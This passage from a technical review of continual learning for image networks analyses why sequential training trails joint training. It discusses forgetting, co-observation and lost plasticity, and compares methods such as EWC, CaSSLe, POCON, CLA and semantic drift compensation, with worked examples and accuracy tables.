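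In the compatible version, joint training failed completely, because the rule "contains something blue, metal or large" fits all three phases at once. Seeing data together therefore helps only if the combined data rule out the shortcuts. A low forgetting score also does not show that a network has learned the right rule. In the same version, the network with replay still classified more than 99% of the test images from phases 1 and 2 correctly after phase 3, even though what it had learned was wrong.

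Random chunks of photographs contain no planted shortcuts, and their statistics are the same on average. The nearest equivalent to a planted shortcut is a pattern that happens to fit the photographs in one chunk but not the rest. If such patterns cause the co-observation effect, it should shrink as chunks get larger, because fewer patterns fit a large sample by chance. With labels, the effect was 3.9 points on CIFAR-100, which had 12,500 images per chunk, and 2.2 points on ImageNet-100, which had about 32,000. These results are consistent with the explanation, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. A proper test would keep the number of chunks fixed and vary the number of images in each.

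Learning accidental patterns from a small sample is overfitting. With random chunks, it is hard to say how a lack of shared features would differ from overfitting to each chunk, and Hess and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two. Either way, a method that only preserves old features would not remove the problem.

### Objections to the decomposition

As in the 2023 study, the ensemble has the advantage of extra features, here four times as many as any other learner. It was still less accurate than incremental joint training, which makes the co-observation result more convincing. When Hess and colleagues compressed the joined features as before, the ensemble's final accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points in the three ResNet experiments and fell by one point for I-JEPA. With the compressed ensemble, missing co-observation lowers accuracy by 2.0 to 4.0 points.

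The ensemble's advantage is more of a problem for the forgetting column. Combining several networks often improves accuracy even when none of them has forgotten anything, and compressing the features doesn't remove that benefit. Some of the difference between naive training and the ensemble may therefore have nothing to do with forgetting, in which case the true share of forgetting is smaller than the table suggests and the co-observation share is larger.

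Conversely, the ensemble may understate what a learner could achieve without forgetting, because its copies come from a network that was forgetting throughout training. The network began each new phase having already lost some features, and may have learned less than if it had kept them. To estimate how much this matters, Hess and colleagues built a second ensemble from networks trained with distillation, which reduces forgetting during training without showing the network any old data. They used LwF with labels and CaSSLe with Barlow Twins. The second ensemble was no better than the first with LwF and only marginally better with CaSSLe, and it stayed well below incremental joint training.

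This control is helpful but incomplete, because distillation also restricts what a network can learn in each phase. That restriction could cancel the benefit of better starting features.

The decomposition also assumes that the ensemble's copies and the incremental joint network lose the same amount of plasticity. Both have gone through the same number of training stages, but the naive network trained on one small chunk at a time, while the incremental joint network trained on a growing collection. If training on small chunks harms later learning more, part of the "co-observation" column is due to lost plasticity. An ensemble of four networks, each trained from random weights on a different chunk, would be a useful addition. These networks could not forget or lose plasticity, but they would get no benefit from earlier chunks.

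Other results in the paper fit Hess and colleagues' interpretation. Distillation brought a single network roughly level with the ensemble, while replay outperformed the ensemble only when it stored many old images. However, the experiments are moderate in scale, and Hess and colleagues say that much larger models might need co-observation either less or more. They also don't claim that a lack of co-observation generally lowers accuracy as much as forgetting does.

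### Lost plasticity

Hess and colleagues attribute the difference between incremental joint training and joint training from scratch to lost plasticity, which Dohare and colleagues had established in *Nature* in 2024 as a problem separate from forgetting. Missing data can't explain the difference, because both networks finish by training on all the data.

The difference could also come from uneven sampling, because incremental joint training uses late images much less often than early ones. This might matter more without labels, since Fini and colleagues note that self-supervised networks improve substantially with longer training. One could test this by training a network from random weights on all the data, with the images sampled in the same uneven proportions. If it matched incremental joint training, the difference would come from the sampling, but if it matched ordinary joint training,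 lost plasticity would be the better explanation.

Training order can have a large effect. In Busch and colleagues' experiment with conflicting shortcuts, incremental joint training scored 72.6% and joint training 95.7%, although both used the same images. In Hess and colleagues' scheme, all 23 points would count as lost plasticity. But the network learned to look for blue objects because it first trained on phase 1 alone, and limited plasticity kept it from fully abandoning that rule when later data contradicted it. The gap therefore comes from both separate training and limited plasticity, and their effects can't be neatly divided.

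The size of this effect depends on the model. Busch and colleagues also tested a system that identifies each object's properties and then classifies the image from them. It scored 69.9% with incremental joint training and 70.8% with joint training, so the order of the data made almost no difference. It was also a weaker learner, scoring 80.3% even when trained without shortcuts.

### Classes that never appear together

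When each phase brings new classes, a network can also lack features because it is never trained to separate classes from different phases. Suppose phase 1 contains red squares and blue squares, and phase 2 contains red circles and blue circles. Colour is enough to separate the classes within each phase, so the network does not need to learn about shape. When it then has to tell all four classes apart, it may have no feature that separates a red square from a red circle, even if it has forgotten nothing.

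An example along these lines appears in Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*. They call colour an intra-task feature here and shape a cross-task feature. To measure what cross-task features are worth, they trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with replay and two different losses. The standard loss compares the score of an image's correct class with the scores of all the classes seen so far. The restricted loss compares it only with classes from the same phase, so nothing in it rewards telling apart classes from different phases. After each phase, they froze the backbone and retrained the head on stored images of all the classes, whichever loss they had used. Final accuracies were:

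| Stored images per class | 10 phases, standard loss | 10 phases, restricted loss | 20 phases, standard loss | 20 phases, restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.8 | 56.6 | 67.0 | 51.8 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 |

In the top row, both networks had access to every image, but the one trained with the restricted loss scored 10.2 points lower with 10 phases and 15.2 points lower with 20. Learning cross-task features therefore requires a loss that compares old classes with new ones, as well as batches that contain images of both. With only five stored images per class, the standard loss did slightly worse than the restricted one, presumably because five examples are too few to learn these comparisons well.

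Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues caution that cross-task features do not account for most of the gap. With 10 phases and 20 stored images per class, training with the restricted loss scored 32 points below the best result in the table. Storing all the images without changing the loss would recover about 22 of those points. They think the most likely source of this gain is transfer between phases, in which learning several groups of classes at once improves the features for each group. Hess and colleagues would also count that transfer as a benefit of co-observation. Some of the 22 points must also come from better training of the head, which had only 20 images per class to learn from instead of 450.

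They also argue that the usual forgetting score exaggerates forgetting in class-incremental learning, because the list of possible answers keeps growing. They propose cumulative forgetting, which fixes the list by testing the network on all the classes from the first k phases and allowing only those classes as answers. The score is the drop from the network's best accuracy on that test. With 20 stored images per class and 10 phases, the usual score was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was 0.4.

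Fixing the list of answers improves the measure of forgetting, but a network can still score low because its accuracy was never high enough to fall far. With five stored images per class, one network had cumulative forgetting of only 1.6 points and a final accuracy of 19.1%.

Ni, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, attempted a full breakdown of the gap. They trained networks with labels on CIFAR-100 in ten phases and removed one problem at a time:

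| | Accuracy | Gain | What they take the gain to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequential training | 9.5 | – | – |
| LwF (distillation) | 28.2 | 18.7 | forgetting of distinctions within a phase |
| LwF with a new head trained on all the data | 47.2 | 19.0 | mismatch between head and features |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 30.2 | confusion between phases |

Ni and colleagues base the label in the last row on probes restricted to one phase at a time. With LwF, such a probe's accuracy on the phase 1 classes was 84.1% after phase 1 and 84.3% after phase 10. At the end of training, LwF's features were close to joint training's on each of the ten phases separately. LwF fell far behind joint training only when the probe had to choose among all 100 classes. The network could distinguish classes it had learned together, but was much worse at distinguishing classes from different phases. Ni and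 colleagues call this inter-phase confusion. Hess and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ni's group for the same idea.

The 30.2 points are what was left after the two earlier steps, so they include anything those steps failed to remove. They may include some forgetting, because a probe on one phase can't detect the loss of features that once helped to separate that phase's classes from those of another. A general loss of plasticity is a less likely explanation, because it should also have lowered accuracy within the later phases. Ni, Tang and Zhuang, who co-wrote this paper, also co-wrote the 2021 self-supervised study. In that study they proposed closing the gap by reducing representation forgetting, but in this paper they concluded that the largest single part of the gap came from something else.

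The same problem has a simple mathematical form. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability that a class-incremental model gives to class j of phase k, for an image x, as a product:

P(class j of phase k | x) = P(class j | x, phase k) × P(phase k | x).

The first factor is the model's prediction when told the phase, and the second is its guess about the phase. If they are 0.9 and 0.6 for the correct class, multiplying them gives that class a probability of 0.54. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the two factors' losses add, giving 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. Kim and colleagues prove that low loss on both factors is necessary and sufficient for low overall loss.

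Methods that give each phase its own protected set of weights can preserve the first factor perfectly. The second then depends on how well each phase's part of the network can tell that an image belongs to another phase, though it trained only on images from its own. Kim and colleagues estimate the probability of each phase by dividing its part's score by the sum of all the parts' scores. Suppose every part gives a score of 0.9 to images from its own phase and 0.1 to all others. With five phases, the correct phase gets a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or 69%. With 50 phases, it gets 0.9/(0.9 + 49 × 0.1), or 16%. The model as a whole is far less certain of the phase, even though each part is as good as before and has forgotten nothing.

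The theorems describe a finished model and don't prove that separate training must make a model poor at judging which phase an image belongs to. In practice, however, this judgement has been a persistent obstacle. The survey *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (Momeni and Liu, 2025) reports that methods combining protected weights with a guess about the phase still have difficulty matching joint training, even when they also store old data. Each part of the network learns its own classes without learning the boundaries between them and the classes of other phases. The parts also compute different features for the same image, which makes their scores hard to compare.

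## Limiting drift during training

The most common way to narrow the gap is to limit how far a network's weights or features can move while it trains on a new phase. Any such limit helps preserve old features but also makes new ones harder to learn, so the methods differ mainly in how much change they allow.

### Penalties on changing the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and memory aware synapses (MAS) restrict the weights themselves. At the end of each phase, they give every weight an importance score. In the next phase, the network minimizes

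loss on the new data + (λ/2) Σ Ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the previous phase, Ωᵢ is its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. EWC computes importance from the squared gradients of the loss on the old data. MAS uses the sensitivity of the network's outputs to each weight, which requires no labels. Moving a weight with importance 10 costs a hundred times as much as moving one with importance 0.1 by the same amount.

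The penalty applies to each weight separately, but the features depend on all the weights together. Very different weights can often produce equally good features for the old classes, and the penalty discourages those solutions. In the 2023 study of feature forgetting, networks trained with MAS learned less in each phase than networks trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Masip and colleagues conclude from the self-supervised literature that weight penalties occasionally retain more than other methods, but with poor plasticity.

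### Matching the old features

Feature distillation lets the weights change as long as the features stay similar. It keeps a frozen copy of the network from the end of the previous phase, passes each new image through both networks, and penalizes the difference between the two feature vectors. LUCIR's Less-Forget loss compares the final features, while PODNet's POD loss compares pooled features from several layers.

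The example of two cats and two dogs shows the drawback. Here the penalty is the average squared distance between old and new features. In the last column, a linear map first does its best to turn the new features back into the old ones:

| Change to the features | Accuracy of a new probe | Penalty, direct matching | Penalty after the best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 100% | 2.5 | 0 |
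| Second number set to zero | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First number set to zero | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Direct matching penalizes the harmless rotation two and a half times as heavily as the collapse that makes cats and dogs inseparable. With the linear map in between, the rotation costs nothing and only lost information is penalized. (An intermediate option is to match how similar each pair of images is, which also allows rotation. Masip and colleagues describe the gains from one such method as modest.)

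Fini and colleagues compared these approaches on CIFAR-100 in five class-incremental phases. CaSSLe uses such a map, which they call a predictor. The brackets give the share of the gap between naive and joint training that each method closed:

| | SimCLR | Barlow Twins | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 48.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
| EWC | 53.6 (28%) | 56.7 (14%) | 56.4 (21%) |
| POD | 51.3 (14%) | 55.9 (10%) | 57.9 (29%) |
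| Less-Forget | 52.5 (21%) | 56.4 (13%) | 58.6 (33%) |
| CaSSLe without the predictor | 52.6 (22%) | 57.3 (18%) | 58.6 (33%) |
| CaSSLe | 58.3 (56%) | 60.4 (37%) | 62.2 (53%) |
| Joint | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.5 |

EWC, direct matching and CaSSLe all had forgetting scores close to zero, so the differences in accuracy between them must come from what the networks learned. Fini and colleagues measured forward transfer, which is a probe's accuracy on the next phase's classes before the network has trained on them, minus a probe's accuracy on a random network. With SimCLR, it was 33.5 for naive training, 33.3 for EWC, 33.8 for both kinds of direct matching and 36.4 for CaSSLe. EWC and direct matching preserved the old features but left them about as useful for new classes as naive training did.

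Tuning doesn't explain CaSSLe's advantage, because Fini and colleagues tried several settings for each competing method but didn't tune CaSSLe. With Barlow Twins, though, direct matching does worse partly because POD and Less-Forget rescale every feature vector to length 1, which removes information that the Barlow Twins loss relies on.

### Predicting the old features

CaSSLe is the standard example of projected distillation. At the start of each phase it freezes a copy of the backbone and projector. Each new photograph yields two altered views, A and B. The current network turns view A into a vector z_A, and the frozen copy turns the same view into z̄_A. The predictor g, a small network with one hidden layer, then tries to reproduce z̄_A from z_A. The whole loss is

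L = L_SSL(z_A, z_B) + L_SSL(g(z_A), z̄_A).

The first term is the ordinary self-supervised loss on the new photographs. The second applies the same loss to the predicted and actual old vectors. With SimCLR, for instance, the prediction must be closer to the old vector of its own photograph than to the vectors of other photographs in the batch. The gradients update the predictor and the current network but not the frozen copy. The two terms have equal weight, so there is no distillation strength to tune.

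The predictor lets the features rotate, stretch, mix and make room for new information, provided that the old features can still be computed from the new ones. Fini and colleagues reason that if the prediction is perfect, the new features are at least as powerful as the old. For a linear probe, this is guaranteed only if the predictor is also linear, because a nonlinear predictor could recover information that the probe can't read. In practice, removing the nonlinearity lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a map close to the one in Gu and colleagues' condition seems to be enough.

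A more serious limit is that the predictor trains only on new photographs. Suppose phase 1 taught the network to tell dog breeds apart and phase 2 contains only vehicles. The features for dog breeds may hardly vary across vehicles, in which case the second term does little to preserve them. Direct matching has the same weakness.

In the ablation, removing the predictor lowered SimCLR's accuracy from 58.3% to 52.6%, about the level of Less-Forget. Barlow Twins lost 3.1 points and BYOL 3.6. Predicting the old features of view B from the current features of view A worked even worse, with SimCLR at 49.3%, barely above naive training. Fini and colleagues suspect that the frozen copy, which never trained on the new classes, gives inconsistent features for two views of the same new photograph.

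How much of the gap CaSSLe closes depends heavily on the loss and the data. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100 the share is (58.3 − 48.9)/(65.8 − 48.9), or 56%. For Barlow Twins on ImageNet-100 it is (68.2 − 63.1)/(80.4 − 63.1), or 29%. The same calculation for all of their main experiments gives:

| | CIFAR-100, new classes | ImageNet-100, new classes | ImageNet-100, random split | DomainNet, new image styles |
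|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 56% | 41% | 37% | 65% |
| MoCoV2+ | 54% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| BYOL | 53% | 3% | −11% | 75% |
| Barlow Twins | 37% | 29% | 40% | 75% |
| SwAV | 24% | 16% | 14% | 94% |
| VICReg | 12% | 19% | 23% | 49% |

With BYOL on the random split, CaSSLe was 0.7 points worse than naive training. Fini and colleagues suggest that remembering matters less when the data in every phase come from the same distribution, and that BYOL's slowly updated copy of the network already preserves some of what it learned earlier.

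DomainNet has about 600,000 images in 345 classes, and each of its six phases uses a different style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches. The high shares there overstate how well CaSSLe preserves old features, because the score counts all six styles equally but the phases run from the largest style to the smallest. Clipart, the smallest style, makes up little of the joint model's training, but the continual learner trains on it last. With Barlow Twins, CaSSLe ended 3.1 points above joint training on clipart and 4.4 points below it on photographs, which came first. Even naive training slightly beat joint training on clipart.

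CaSSLe adds about 30% to both the memory and the time that training needs.

### PFR, PNR, POCON and Branch-Tuning

PFR differs from CaSSLe only in details. Cignoni, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *CLA*, write both in one formula:

L = L_SSL(z₁, z₂) + (ω/2) [L_align(a(z₁), z₁_old) + L_align(a(z₂), z₂_old)].

Here z₁ and z₂ are the current vectors for the two views, z₁_old and z₂_old are the frozen copy's vectors, and a is the predictor. CaSSLe sets ω to 1, uses the self-supervised loss for L_align and takes the vectors after the projector. PFR uses cosine similarity for L_align and takes the vectors before the projector, so it directly protects the features that a probe will use. PFR also requires choosing ω, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues set to 25. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 with four or five phases, the two methods finished within 1.5 points of each other.

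PNR keeps the predictor but changes which vectors the loss pushes apart. Masip and colleagues describe it as contrasting the outputs of the current and previous models so that the features of new images don't overlap with those learned earlier. In Tran and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, PNR scored only 0.2 points higher than CaSSLe.

POCON gives new learning more freedom by moving it to a separate network. Gomez-Villa and colleagues argue that CaSSLe and PFR still limit plasticity, because the same network has to learn the new data and stay predictive of the old features at once. POCON splits the work into three stages:

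1. A network called the expert trains on the new phase with the ordinary self-supervised loss and no restriction at all.
2. The main network learns from two frozen teachers, the expert and its own earlier self. One predictor maps its features to the expert's, and another maps them to its earlier ones. Only the new phase's images are used.
3. The main network's weights are copied into the expert, which is then ready for the next phase.

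(The printed loss for the second stage applies the first predictor to the expert's features instead, contrary to the description in the text. Anyone implementing POCON should follow the text. Under the printed version, the main network's features would only have to be predictable from the expert's and would not need to contain what the expert had learned.)

To test the argument about plasticity, Gomez-Villa and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 phases and measured accuracy on each phase's classes right after training on them. POCON was more accurate than PFR in most phases. It also retained more of phases 1, 8 and 15, the three they followed through later training. On ImageNet-100 in 20 phases, POCON's final accuracy was 5.4 points higher than CaSSLe's.

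Extra training may account for some of POCON's lead over CaSSLe. On ImageNet-100, POCON trains the expert for 200 epochs per phase and the main network for another 400, whereas CaSSLe usually trains for 400 per phase. A fair test would give CaSSLe the same 600 epochs.

Copying the main network into the expert requires both to have the same architecture. Gomez-Villa and colleagues therefore also offer a version that trains the new expert to predict the main network's features. The expert can then be much smaller, so it could run on a robot, for example, while the main network stays in a data centre.

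Branch-Tuning, which Masip and colleagues class as an architectural method, also separates new learning from old. It freezes the existing layers, trains a temporary branch beside each one on the new phase's data, and then merges the branches into the original layers. If a layer multiplies its input x by W and its branch multiplies it by B, their sum is Wx + Bx = (W + B)x, so a single layer with weights W + B can replace both and the network doesn't grow. But merging changes the layer's weights from W to W + B, so freezing W during training doesn't guarantee that the old features survive.

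### Online streams

CaSSLe, PFR and the standard version of POCON must know when a phase ends, because that is when they freeze their copy. An online learner doesn't have this information. CLA replaces the frozen copy with a running average of the network's own weights, which it updates after each batch:

θ_avg ← 0.999 θ_avg + 0.001 θ.

The average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, so it changes more slowly than the network but still eventually drifts away from the early phases.

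Cignoni and colleagues tested CLA with the SimSiam loss on streams of 20 phases that delivered ten new images at a time. They gave every method the same budget, measured by the number of images that pass through backpropagation. CLA-E is a version that adds 128 stored images to each batch and aligns only those, which leaves the features of the new images free to change. Final accuracies were:

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
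|---|---|---|
| **Small budget, no stored images** | | |
| Naive | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| CLA | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| CaSSLe, told where phases end | 24.2 | 27.2 |
| Joint | 22.1 | 22.0 |
| **Large budget, stored images** | | |
| Replay without alignment | 40.5 | 38.0 |
| CLA-E | 43.1 | 44.4 |
| Joint | 39.9 | 40.9 |

CLA beat joint training at both budgets, but only because the joint network had so little training. The small budget allowed it three passes over the data and the large one about 42, while Fini and colleagues used 500 on CIFAR-100. When Cignoni and colleagues doubled the large budget by training on each incoming batch six times instead of three, joint training overtook every online method, all of which had stopped improving. More passes over the same few images mainly lead to overfitting, and Cignoni and colleagues conclude that these methods need larger batches or a larger memory to make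 use of more computation. Masip and colleagues therefore regard CLA as an aid to early training rather than a complete method for continual learning. When Cignoni and colleagues started with CLA and then switched to joint training, the network ended up better than one trained jointly throughout.

The benefit of alignment also depends on which images the memory keeps. The table's figures come from a memory of 2,000 images that always discards the oldest. A single phase contains more images than that, so most of CLA-E's gain over plain replay can't come from revisiting earlier phases. With a memory that keeps a random sample of the whole stream, CLA-E scored 34.4% on ImageNet-100, below plain replay's 40.8%.

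### Methods for training with labels

Projected distillation also works when labels are available. When Fini and colleagues combined CaSSLe with a supervised contrastive loss and trained on ImageNet-100 in five phases, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 69.6%. With a random split, it rose from 74.3% to 76.9%.

Other supervised methods try to learn features that will need less changing later. In *Mimicking the Oracle*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) began by training a joint model on all 100 classes of ImageNet-100, which a real continual learner could not do. They then trained a continual learner on the first 50 classes, with an extra loss that pushed its features toward the joint model's, and used LUCIR unchanged from the second phase on. Accuracy at the end of the first phase hardly improved, but accuracy in the later phases rose clearly. This fits Kim and Han's finding that LUCIR's features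 barely improve after a large first phase, since any weakness they start with will then persist.

To find out what was better about the joint model's features, Shi and colleagues trained networks on 10, 25, 50 and 100 classes. For each class, they measured how much of the variance in its features lay in the few directions that varied most. In the network trained on 10 classes, about ten directions held nearly all of the variance. The more classes a network had trained on, the more evenly each class's features spread across directions.

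Their method, class-wise decorrelation (CwD), encourages this even spread without a joint model. During the first phase, it standardizes the features of each class in a batch, computes their correlation matrix K, and adds the sum of K's squared entries to the loss, with a suitable weight. If λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of K, which give the variance along each of its d principal directions, then

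Σ (λᵢ − 1)² = (sum of the squared entries of K) − d.

The eigenvalues always average 1, so reducing the squared entries makes the eigenvalues more equal. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, and both sides equal 1.28. If the features are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and both sides are zero.

Shi and colleagues added CwD to LUCIR, PODNet and AANet, with 20 stored images per class. This raised average accuracy over the phases by 0.5 to 3.9 points. The largest gain, from 53.0% to 56.8%, was for LUCIR on CIFAR-100 with 50 classes in the first phase and two in each later phase. Gains were generally larger when each phase added fewer classes and when fewer images were stored. Because CwD barely changes accuracy in the first phase, it probably raises final accuracy more than average accuracy. Making the penalty too strong lowered accuracy,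 perhaps because the classes spread so far that they overlapped.

Another 2021 paper by Ni, Zhuang and others, *Alleviate Representation Overlapping in Class Incremental Learning by Contrastive Class Concentration*, addresses representation overlap. Ni and colleagues credit it with the term "representation forgetting". As its title indicates, it proposes to concentrate each class with a contrastive loss, whereas CwD spreads each class out. The two aims are compatible up to a point, because a class can vary in many directions and still be compact compared with its distance from other classes.

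A more recent method, *DRDN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives part of the network the same goal in every phase. *DRDN* uses a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. For each phase, it adds extra tokens that learn to recognize that phase's classes and then stay frozen. All phases share the remaining layers, called the backbone. The backbone learns from labels and also learns to reconstruct images in which three quarters of the patches are hidden. The reconstruction loss updates the backbone and a small decoder but never the phase-specific tokens. This is meant to keep the backbone learning general visual structure, including features that the current classes don't require. *DRDN* also uses stored images and distils the previous network's outputs.

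On CIFAR-100 split into ten phases, DRDN reached an average accuracy of 77.2%, 3.5 points above DyTox, an earlier method with phase-specific tokens, and 1.4 points above DKT, a later one. With 20 phases, its lead over DyTox was 3.8 points. Huang and colleagues describe this as a growing advantage, but the increase of about 0.2 points is smaller than the variation of 0.3 they report between random seeds.

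Their diagnosis of what DyTox lacks is less convincing than the gain in accuracy. They found that 90.4% of its errors confused classes from different phases, and took this as evidence that cross-phase confusion is the main problem. But with ten phases of ten classes, 90 of the 99 possible wrong answers for any image belong to other phases, so errors spread at random would cross phases 90.9% of the time.

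### The projector and grayscale images

Ordinary self-supervised training already contains parts that may limit drift. In their 2021 self-supervised study, Ni and colleagues removed some of these one at a time, using ImageNet-100 in five phases and testing with a linear probe on the classes seen so far:

| | After phase 1 (20 classes) | After phase 5 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.5 | 71 |
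| No projector | 85.6 | 59 |
| No grayscale | about 80 | 60.3 |

Removing the projector, which sits between the backbone and the loss, lowered accuracy by 2 points after the first phase and by 12 after the last. The projector's size made little difference, and starting each phase with a new one lowered accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, so having a projector matters more than what it has learned. Ni and colleagues compare it to a buffer that absorbs changes the loss would otherwise force on the backbone. In support, they found that distances between phase 1 images stayed much the same in the backbone's features during later phases but shifted steadily in the projector's output.

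Results from Fini and colleagues fit this account. They classified images by their nearest neighbours, using features from before or after the projector. With naive Barlow Twins training, accuracy was 59.1% before the projector and 34.4% after it. CaSSLe raised these accuracies by 4.3 and 18.8 points, respectively. Distillation after the projector thus mostly improves the features after the projector, which a probe never uses. This may be one reason why it closes so little of the gap for some losses.

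Grayscale augmentation turns some of the training views grey at random. Without it, final accuracy was almost 11 points lower, but about 7 points of that gap were already there after the first phase, before the network could forget anything. The evidence that grayscale reduces forgetting is therefore weaker than the evidence that the projector does. Ni and colleagues argue that random colour changes add a different kind of noise in each phase and that grey images provide a common baseline. However, the colour changes are just as random in joint training. A simpler explanation is that two views of a photograph usually have similar colours, so a network that never sees grey images can match them by colour and has less need to learn shapes.

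Both parts also improve features in general, so removing them would probably hurt a joint model too. Showing that they narrow the gap to joint training would require removing them from the joint model as well.

### Distillation compared with a learner that cannot forget

In their co-observation study, Hess and colleagues also compared the ensemble of saved copies with distillation on ImageNet-100 in four random chunks. With labels they used LwF, which trains the network to reproduce its earlier self's class probabilities, and with Barlow Twins they used CaSSLe. Probe accuracies were:

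| | After chunk 2 | After chunk 3 | After chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | | | |
| Naive | 76.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| LwF | 77.4 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| Ensemble | 77.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Incremental joint | 79.6 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| **Barlow Twins** | | | |
| Naive | 69.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| CaSSLe | 70.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Ensemble | 69.8 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Ensemble, compressed | 70.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Incremental joint | 71.6 | 73.3 | 73.5 |

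Distillation roughly matched the ensemble. LwF finished 0.6 points below the ensemble, while CaSSLe finished 0.8 points above it and 0.5 above the compressed ensemble. These differences are small given three runs each and standard errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points, and Hess and colleagues treat the methods as equal. A slight lead for CaSSLe would be plausible, because the ensemble's copies come from a network that was forgetting as it trained.

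Both methods still fell short of incremental joint training, LwF by 2.8 points and CaSSLe by 1.4. Hess and colleagues conclude that distillation retains knowledge but doesn't replace training on all the data together, since the teacher model never learned the missing features either. LwF closed 31% of the gap to joint training from scratch and CaSSLe 39%, close to the 40% calculated from Fini and colleagues' figures for Barlow Twins on five random chunks. On splits like these, preserving old features better would probably add little. It may help more with class-incremental phases, where naive training forgets more, but Hess and colleagues did not run this comparison on them.

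## Estimating drift and correcting the classifier for it

A method can let the features move and then update its record of where the old classes lie, instead of limiting the movement. The record is usually one mean feature vector per class, called a prototype. A nearest-class-mean classifier assigns each test image to the class whose mean is closest to the image's features. The classifier needs no stored images, but a mean saved after phase 1 describes the network's features at that point, and by phase 5 the network has had four more rounds of training.

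In the example of two cats and two dogs, the saved means are (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. After the 90-degree rotation, the cats' features are (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), so their true mean is (0, 1). The cat at (−0.5, 1) is now closer to the saved dog mean (1.12) than to the saved cat mean (1.80), so the classifier labels it a dog. New classes don't have this problem, because their means come from the current network. Predictions therefore become biased toward the most recent classes, as *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) points out.

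Classifying with outdated class means can still be more accurate than using the network's ordinary head. Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten phases with LwF. At the end, the network's own head reached 26.6% accuracy, while classifying with the saved class means reached 40.5%.

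### Semantic drift compensation

The first widely used correction comes from Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*. Semantic drift compensation (SDC) estimates how far an old class has moved from the movement of new images near it. After each phase:

1. Pass every new image through the network as it was before the phase and as it is now. The difference between the two feature vectors is the image's movement, δᵢ.
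2. For an old class with saved mean μ, give each new image the weight wᵢ = exp(−‖zᵢ − μ‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ is the image's old feature vector and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. Add the weighted average movement, Σ wᵢδᵢ / Σ wᵢ, to μ.
4. Save the corrected mean and repeat the procedure after the next phase.

Suppose the saved cat mean is (1, 0), σ is 1, and phase 2 has three images:

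| New image | Old features | New features | Movement | Distance from cat mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1.4, 1.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2.6, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.41 | 0.37 |
| C | (1, 2) | (2.0, 1.6) | (1.0, −0.4) | 2.00 | 0.14 |

The weighted average movement is (0.54, 0.19), so the corrected cat mean is (1.54, 0.19). Image C moved quite differently from the others but has little influence on the average because it started furthest from the cat mean.

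Yu and colleagues tested SDC on photographs of 200 bird species and 100 kinds of flower, each in six phases. The networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and their training loss pulled images of the same class together. Final accuracies were:

| | Birds, saved means | Birds, SDC | Flowers, saved means | Flowers, SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 37.4 | 49.3 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| Distillation | 51.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
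| MAS | 51.9 | 54.4 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| EWC | 54.2 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| Frozen after phase 1 | 50.3 | – | 76.9 | – |

SDC helped in every row, but a network frozen after phase 1 still beat fine-tuning with SDC on both datasets. SDC clearly beat the frozen network on both only when combined with EWC. Yu and colleagues likewise found that, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 with half the classes in the first phase, methods without stored images did not do significantly better than freezing the network.

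### When the estimate fails

SDC assumes that an old class moves in the same direction as the new images around it. A rotation breaks this assumption, because points in different places move in different directions. If the features in the example rotate by 90 degrees, images A, B and C move by (−2, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). SDC puts the cat mean at (−1.45, 0.21), which is 1.65 from its true position at (0, 1). Without the correction, the error would have been 1.41.

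The estimate is also less accurate when few new images lie near the old class. On CIFAR-100 split into five equal phases, Goswami and colleagues compared SDC's estimates with the true movements, computed from the old images. The cosine similarity between the two averaged only about 0.15, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For some classes it was negative, so the correction moved the mean the wrong way.

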